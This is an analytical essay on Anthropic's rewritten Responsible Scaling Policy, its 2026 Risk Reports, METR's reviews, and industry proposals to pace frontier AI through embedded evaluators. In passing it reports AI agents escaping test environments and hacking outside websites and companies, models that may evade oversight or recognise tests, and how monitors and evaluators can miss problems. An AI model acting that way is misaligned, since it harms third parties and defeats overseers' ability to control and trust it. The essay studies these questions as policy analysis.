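The timing counts against Anthropic. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas replied that there had been no single moment, but that staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the promise still in its opening. The rewrite was only a proposal then, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board did not approve it until shortly before its release. But for about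 a year, Anthropic's public policy contained a promise that the employee working hardest on the policy wanted to remove, and outsiders had no way of knowing this.

### Whether the change was wise

Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable, given what Anthropic was trying to do, and thought the company was right to abandon it. He would have liked Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thought that stopping because of the policy would look as if the company had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Mowshowitz said that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it had said it would. He was glad that the company had announced the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word at the next release.

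He argued that if a commitment depends on what others do, a company should say so when it makes the commitment. A company that breaks a promise for good reasons has still broken it, in his view, and people should trust its next promise less. He now regarded everything in the policy as a statement of intent and objected when employees kept using the word "committed". He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported at the end of November might eventually qualify, but it was only days old in early December.

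Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, falling behind its competitors. It could keep the pledge and use the relaxation clause, which would reward the company for arguing that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place, and they considered the new Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company, a real gain.

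They made two criticisms that are hard to answer. The first is that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals and would have put little burden on it, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models. The second is that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone.

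Chris Painter of METR read the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He took it as more evidence that society was unprepared. He liked the emphasis on public risk reporting, but told TIME that without a fixed threshold, the danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

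Painter's worry is relevant to Karnofsky's best argument, which is that if staff hesitate to report that a model is dangerous because the consequences are so severe, removing the consequences will make their reports more honest. But removing them also takes away much of the reason for wanting the reports. Anthropic could have addressed the same problem by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would have kept the consequences while taking the decision away from the people under pressure. Karnofsky replies that hardly any suitable reviewers existed, and that the requirements would still have been impossible to meet.

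Within months of the change, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the new policy's research threshold. That threshold uses the same measure as the old one, which called for protection against state-backed hackers. If Karnofsky was right that such protection could not be achieved in time, version 2.2 could have required Anthropic to stop training in the summer of 2026. He was therefore right that the change was urgent, but critics can fairly answer that Anthropic removed the promise just before it would have had to keep it.

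### What it costs to amend a pledge

Because of the time inconsistency problem, a company that can amend its own pledge will probably do so once keeping the pledge costs more than changing it. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $10 billion, and amending the policy would cost it $3 billion in lost trust, staff and political support. The developer would amend the policy. It would pause only if amending cost more than $10 billion, and that threshold rises as the models become more valuable.

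The two sides disagreed about how outsiders should respond when a company revises a commitment. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz answered that people getting angry was the only enforcement the pledge had ever had. Both have a point. Punishing every change equally would leave companies stuck with their early mistakes, such as the placeholder tests in version 1.0. But if companies could change a pledge without any punishment, it would only describe what they currently think best, and nobody would need it in writing.

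The rewrite took Anthropic about a year of work. It had no obvious legal consequences, because California's law allows such changes.

The damage to Anthropic's reputation lasted. Most mainstream coverage described the company as walking back its safety promises, and in October Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI still listed version 3.0 among nine complaints against it. In a long public reply, Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of the other matters better but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Among the safety decisions that he said had set the company back, he listed keeping the Mythos models from general release between February and June, which he said had probably used up much of a lead of several months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). If so, Anthropic gave up more of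 its lead in the months after it dropped the pledge than it had ever given up because of the pledge.

Any damage among the general public is hard to detect. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart around the same time, after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The refusal probably won over far more people than the policy change put off.

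There is little evidence of how Anthropic's staff viewed the change. Thomas wrote that he felt something like grief for the spirit of version 1.0, but he thought the new policy was better. Hubinger also defended the change, and another employee, Sam Bowman, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. Before Anthropic rewrote the policy, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, had urged employees to ask whether their leaders would break promises to them to avoid falling behind in the race. Most employees who spoke publicly seem to have decided that this promise was worth breaking. Employees with large shareholdings also have a strong financial reason to stay, so the absence of a revolt would be only weak evidence that staff approved.

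Ó hÉigeartaigh alleged that Anthropic had used the pledge to attract people worried about safety. Thomas agreed that it had definitely played some role, though a smaller one than the talk of not pushing the frontier. Anthropic kept the people it had already hired on that basis, but it may find future recruits harder to persuade. No one has published figures that would show this.

Investors do not appear to have minded. By October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Investors might well prefer a company that has not promised to stop work while its competitors continue.

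The effect on regulators is the least certain and possibly the most important. Ó hÉigeartaigh also alleged that Anthropic had used its pledge to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas replied that the aim had been to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked, and that this had failed. Karnofsky thought officials might now dismiss company promises as empty, or might conclude that they could not leave safety to the companies, and he considered both conclusions mostly true. Calvin's complaints, which began with a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, suggest that the company had lost some goodwill among the advocates it would need to pass a law.

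A company could also deliberately increase the penalty for breaking its commitments. A commenter on *When AI builds itself*, a forum post from June 2026, suggested that Anthropic give anyone who paid it $100 billion the right to sue if it broke or changed its policy within five years. This would be a much stronger commitment than any in the policy, but an investor whose $100 billion depended on Anthropic's success might be the last person to insist on a pause. The right to sue would be more effective if it were held by someone with no stake in the company.

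### Whether other companies followed

Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without adding anything like the Risk Reports. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because several had already loosened their terms. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tied some safeguards to their rivals' behaviour. Within days of the change, Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

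For at least six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI left in place its own written promise to halt development at the Critical level. It announced a revision in August 2026, once it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached that level. The prospect of having to honor the promise explains that timing better than Anthropic's example does.

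## Testing whether the conditions for a pause are met (February to August 2026)

To work out whether Appendix A of its policy requires a delay, Anthropic has to know how capable its own models are, how far behind its closest rival is, and how good its rivals' safeguards are. Its own models' capabilities should be the easiest of these to assess, but the Risk Reports it published in February and August 2026 relied on tests that had become too easy for the models. METR, which reviewed the sections on automated research, thought Anthropic might have failed to notice a model crossing its threshold.

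### What doubled progress means

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a competitive cost is up to about five times the cost of the staff.

In the policy's example, doubling the pace of progress means that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold, because gains compound. In a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Twice that pace fits two such years into one, which multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81. In general, a year at *m* times the normal pace multiplies effective compute by 9^*m*, so a developer that raised its yearly gain from ninefold to 18-fold would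 be moving at only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity might not double progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

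Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice. It said version 3.1, in April, included some substantive changes to better reflect its intent, but gave little further explanation. It was more specific about version 3.4, in July. A question had come up about whether steady or slowing progress would meet the threshold if it was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, and Anthropic decided that it would not.

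For example, suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but help from AI brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, but overall progress would look normal. Anthropic argues that the two effects might continue to cancel out, so there would be no strong reason to expect acceleration. It wants the threshold to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. It admits that this has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

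The argument is sound as a forecast, but the case it excludes could still be dangerous. If the shortage ended, progress could double almost immediately at a company whose research already depended on AI.

The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's assessment date for Anthropic's models, but it probably did not decide the result. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, so the excluded case would not have applied.

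In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz found the new definition harder to parse but acceptable. He was more worried about the habit of rewriting thresholds. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he expected any leading company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result. He accepted that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a threshold is about to apply.

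### The February report and its survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, and judged the model far from able to automate the work of Anthropic's researchers.

The company's usual tests no longer supported that judgement very well. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. Anthropic had decided that a model scoring below 0.6 on another set could not be as capable as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving. It thought the pace had been fairly steady for a year but had low confidence in that estimate.

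Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and lacked the knowledge of the company needed to set priorities. They also estimated that it had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. A doubling of productivity does not meet the policy's threshold, but it is a good reason to look closely at whether progress is accelerating.

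METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Most of its criticisms concerned the survey:

- The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50 percent, so a respondent who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 percent.
- Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been answering a different question or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought such follow-ups could push people towards answers that implied less risk.
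- The survey told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

One of the five never directly answered the main question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no, and it expected the company to correct the report.

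METR's more basic criticism was that Anthropic had looked for a model that could replace researchers completely, when AI could speed up progress dramatically without doing that. For example, models could do all the programming, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic recognises this possibility in its policy, so a survey about replacing staff could not establish whether a model had met the threshold.

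METR accepted the low rating because of its own tests, and because Opus 4.6 had been available to the public for months without credible reports that it was automating a scientific field. Evidence from public use is useful, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model, and it doesn't exist for a model that stays inside the company.

The review was also out of date by the time METR finished it in late April, because it did not cover Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had assessed that month. According to *Section 2*, a summary of that assessment, Anthropic found that capabilities had risen faster than the previous trend but attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold. This time the judgement depended on what had caused the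 acceleration, which is much harder for an outsider to check than a test score.

### Model 2 and the August report

In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used both models heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous work by AI agents. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company said Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains but does not intend to release.

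Anthropic was less sure of its conclusions about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In CoBench, a newer test, a model must find the underlying causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level.

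On Anthropic's general capabilities index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. Mowshowitz equated that to about a month of progress but suspected it was an underestimate, because Anthropic had probably not given an internal research model the full range of general skills. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the test, even when a company with full access compares two of its own models.

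Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against what their developers intend, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating depends largely on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the models might be better at this, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If so, reassuring test results would be much weaker evidence of low risk.

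Mowshowitz leaned towards a "medium" rating. He pointed out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which makes it hard to say how much the risk had risen. The higher rating did not oblige Anthropic to pause, because Appendix A depends on a model's ability to automate research. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

### How close the August judgement was

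Anthropic estimated in August that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. In the policy's example, a factor of two means an 81-fold yearly gain, and 1.97 would mean about 76-fold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not met the threshold.

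METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed a longer investigation by staff working inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Applied to the policy's example, that interval corresponds to yearly gains of 27-fold to about 470-fold. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but considered that very uncertain too.

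There is too much uncertainty to say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of exactly two. A cautious company could treat the threshold as met once it could no longer rule out having crossed it, as Anthropic did with the weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4.

There is a reasonable case for not treating a borderline result as an emergency. Anthropic regards doubled progress as an early warning. The danger it fears most, in a description Mowshowitz quotes, is effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, which by the policy's arithmetic would be roughly three to ten times the normal pace. METR also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

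Warnings of an acceleration may come too late to be useful, though. Anthropic told prospective investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of Anthropic's assessment of its models. A four-month delay starting in mid-July would have been almost over before outsiders could read an independent opinion on whether Anthropic owed one.

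In November, Anthropic partly avoided the problem of late evidence by declaring the threshold met based on what it expected from future models. This use of the rule is more cautious but harder to check, because the forecasts were among the material that Anthropic did not let METR publish. A day before the declaration, Anthropic had said in its safety assessment of Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think that model met the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because the assessment concerned only Mythos 5.2.

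### Whether Anthropic has ever found that it was in the lead

There is no public sign that Anthropic's promise to delay has taken effect. In February, April and August, Anthropic judged that its models had not met the threshold for automated research. At those times, the promise could have applied only if Anthropic expected to meet the threshold imminently and had clear evidence of its lead. After declaring the threshold met in November, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner.

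Nor did the Risk Reports have to include a detailed comparison with competitors, because Anthropic rated the risks as low.

Anthropic's way of measuring absolute risk also left out rivals' actual safeguards. In February, it asked how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. This prevents Anthropic from excusing its own risks by pointing to a worse company. But a careless competitor would not affect the rating, however dangerous its models were, so the rating cannot show whether rivals have strong safety measures.

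Under these rules, Anthropic might publish its first full comparison only when the risk is already high and it wants to continue. Outsiders would have no earlier comparisons to judge it against. A short assessment of competitors in every Risk Report would help, even if much of it had to stay uncertain.

### What outsiders can see of a lead

People outside the companies usually estimate a lead by comparing released models. If a rival releases an equally capable model three months after the leader, the leader appears to be three months ahead. But each company may have had its model for some time before releasing it. The leader's actual lead is

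*R* + *h* − *k*,

where *R* is the gap between the release dates, *h* is how long the leader kept its model internal, and *k* is how long the rival did.

| Gap between releases | Leader's model stays internal for | Rival's model stays internal for | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | None |

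The same public gap could therefore mean a long lead or none. The leader knows *h* but has to guess *k*. If it kept its own model internal for four months, its lead in this example is 7 − *k* months. To show that the lead was at least two months, it would need good evidence that the rival kept its model internal for no more than five. Even then, it would only know the lead at the time the two companies built those models, and the lead may have changed since.

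A model that is never released, such as Model 2, does not appear in this comparison. Outsiders learned of Model 2 only because Anthropic's policy required a report on certain internal models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quoted the policy commentator Dave Kasten as saying that the US government, too, did not know of Mythos until Anthropic had been using it internally for about a month.

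Benchmarks can mislead even when outsiders know that a model exists. Some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The research group Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was much stronger. A comparison based on the early version would have made Anthropic's lead look far smaller than it was.

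Tests that have become too easy cause a similar error. Two models that both score close to the maximum look equal, even if one is much better at harder work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' AI research abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

Measures of the speed of progress are also hard to convert into an estimate of a developer's lead. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. The difference might mean that Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

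Anthropic could give outsiders better evidence, but some of it would help its rivals. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and told METR that this was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The concern is legitimate, because publishing the methods behind a lead could shorten it. An evaluator with access to several companies could compare them without publishing their secrets, and by November METR had agreements to place evaluators inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

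### How hard it is to check safeguards

A company can be wrong even about its own safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. The February report had described such filters as one of Anthropic's main protections against misuse, and they were already off for contractors when Anthropic published it.

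Anthropic also failed to notice for months that it had mistakenly given models internet access during tests. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 test runs with this access, and models hacked real websites in three of them. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, says the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

These cases make it difficult to see how Anthropic could have "strong evidence" that every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument, which its promise to match careful competitors requires. A competitor could have described its filters accurately without knowing that they were off for some users. The cases don't show that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than its competitors', since Anthropic found and published its problems and another company might have similar ones that it has not found.

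The August report contains some of the detail needed for such a judgement. Anthropic explained which kinds of internal use its automated monitors check, how often they do so, and how well the monitors performed in tests. Mowshowitz notes that the second stage of monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the real problems. If each developer published comparable figures, outsiders could at least start to compare their safeguards.

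One company's disclosure can also help another find its own failures. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

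## Company leaders offer to slow down if others do (September 2025 to September 2026)

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to do the same. Another hunger striker, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, wanted that company to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

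Trazzi and Sheremet asked Hassabis to promise very little, since he would have given up nothing unless every major rival joined in. Google DeepMind replied that safety, security and governance were top priorities, but did not make the promise. Its lawyers might have objected even to such a limited promise, because a public offer to stop if competitors stop can look like an invitation to an illegal agreement.

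At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought he would. He was giving his own opinion, on a condition that nobody expected to be met, and he did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

On a panel with Hassabis, Dario Amodei said that he would also like more time, but that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace would be up to him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. He was gloomier the following week in a 38-page essay, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going.

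### Two proposals in June

Anthropic went further on 4 June, in an essay about AI systems that could design and build their own successors. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Felstead quotes it as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify what other developers were doing and those at or near the frontier did the same.

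The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) overstated Anthropic's position. Anthropic had made a conditional offer, phrased as a prediction of its own behaviour. It did not turn the offer into policy, and when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy a month later, it left the scenarios about competitors unchanged.

The condition was also hard to meet, because several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic compared this to nuclear arms control but thought it would be harder, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. It added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It planned to talk to governments, researchers and other companies over the following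 months about how such a system might work.

In a post a few days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, it would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The proposal was clearer than Anthropic's essay about who would decide, but it relied on a body that did not exist. Altman and Pachocki did not offer to slow OpenAI down in the meantime, and their post listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals.

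### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In late July, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", including the technology and institutions this would require.

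The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this was why so many people could sign, because someone who believed the evidence did not yet justify a slowdown could still want the means to carry one out. He counted 1,224 signatures at publication and about 90 more when he wrote his post the next day.

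Amodei signed, as did Pachocki and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company appeared on the list. Early figures that Mowshowitz quotes, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn, show how unevenly the support was spread:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

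The majority who did not sign may have disagreed, not cared or never seen the statement, so these shares are weak evidence of their views. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman had also used the words "at some point" in February 2023. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

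The signatories disagreed about what pacing meant, so a statement they could all sign had to leave out the speed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than that summer's. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

Some opponents feared that any international body able to slow AI would give a small group control over everyone's future. Others suspected the companies of protecting their profits. Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, argued in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many opponents expected less from AI. They pictured progress that was fast by historical standards but never explosive, so they saw only downsides to slowing it. A lot of money was also at stake, as Axios estimated that companies whose value was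 tied to AI made up about 40 percent of the American stock market.

The worry about control is the most serious of these. Supporters replied that they were asking only for the ability to slow down, which is true, but building that ability makes it more likely that someone will use it, and some of the signatories hoped someone would. The worry is weaker when compared with the alternative, because if automated research did take off, a few companies would decide the pace for everyone, with even less outside control.

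Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement understated the danger, because phrases such as "emerging risks" let a reader picture ordinary security problems while many signatories had human extinction in mind. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejected the premise that no company could stop alone. He argued that the situation was now so dangerous that capabilities research at a frontier developer was irrational, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

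The situation had changed on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, quoted their companies' old promises to pause, and told them to keep their word. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn the promise he quoted. OpenAI's promise was still in force, and the company had just told the public that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

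### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. By then, Pachocki had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He asked every frontier developer to behave as if the incident had been its own.

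He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not scheme or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models offered an almost endless supply of evidence about what goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down late, and it matches the plans to save most of a lead until AI systems can take over research. But Karnofsky had thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and some of the alignment work that Amodei now wanted time for might have started then.

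Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

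Anthropic's only unconditional promise in the essay was the first step, letting people observe the company. The second step depended on the rest of the industry and, because of competition law, on the government, and the third depended on China. Amodei made no promise about Anthropic's pace, and he specified that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported Altman's and Musk's support the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Endorsing the idea did not by itself require the companies to do anything.

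The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he decided that 50 was too generous and 85 was closer. The comparison fits if nobody can tell where the edge is. Amodei would answer that the outside evaluators and the time gained would help developers see it, but that depends on how good the evaluators' tests are.

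Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry set its own speed. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's position is a reason to doubt any promise Amodei makes. Its lead also makes the proposal slightly more credible, because the leader usually has the most to lose from a slowdown, unless the slowdown preserves that lead.

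### How embedded evaluators could make a pledge checkable

A conditional pledge, like the one in the two-developer game, holds only if each company is likely enough to catch the other cheating. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has stopped training or is just between projects.

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see whether it has stopped. They could check which training runs are under way, how much computing power each one uses, and whether staff have started using a new model internally. They could then report only whether the company has stopped, without revealing how it trains its models. Amodei called this kind of access the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. If the same organisation had evaluators inside two rivals, it could tell each whether the other was keeping its commitment.

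Anthropic carried out its promise in October. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

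METR therefore has people inside both companies, which is most of what a mutual pledge between them would need. But neither company has announced that METR will tell it when the other stops, and several other things would have to change before anyone could rely on the arrangement.

A conditional pause also depends on how quickly a company learns that its rival has resumed. If a company promises to stay paused until then and finds out two weeks after the restart, it loses about two weeks of its lead. METR's review of the August Risk Report came nearly four months after the assessment date, and a delay that long could use up the whole lead of a company that kept its promise. A pledge would need a short, fixed deadline for reporting a restart, and OpenAI's right to ask for delays would have to exclude those reports.

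The evaluators would also need to know about all of a company's computing power. With six people at Anthropic, there is about one evaluator for every 930 employees, based on the July figures, and they can check only what they know exists. A company that wanted to cheat could rent computers elsewhere or keep running smaller experiments that improve its algorithms. Billing records would help detect the rented computers. The experiments would be harder to police, because a rule that allowed safety research would have to separate it from research that makes models more capable.

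In his newsletter, Karpf objected to the comparison with banking, arguing that bank supervisors matter only when a government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish what it finds, but it cannot fine Anthropic or order it to stop. This is a strong objection to using evaluators as a substitute for regulation, but a weaker one to a mutual pledge. If one company breaks the pledge, its rival can punish it by resuming development, so the evaluators only have to make sure that the rival finds out.

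A company can also end a voluntary arrangement. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat bills in several states, including Massachusetts, that would have made outside audits compulsory. A company may have good reasons to dislike a particular bill, but a rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI's evaluators would want to know that OpenAI could not dismiss them during a pause.

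### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that they agreed frontier developers should have:

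- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
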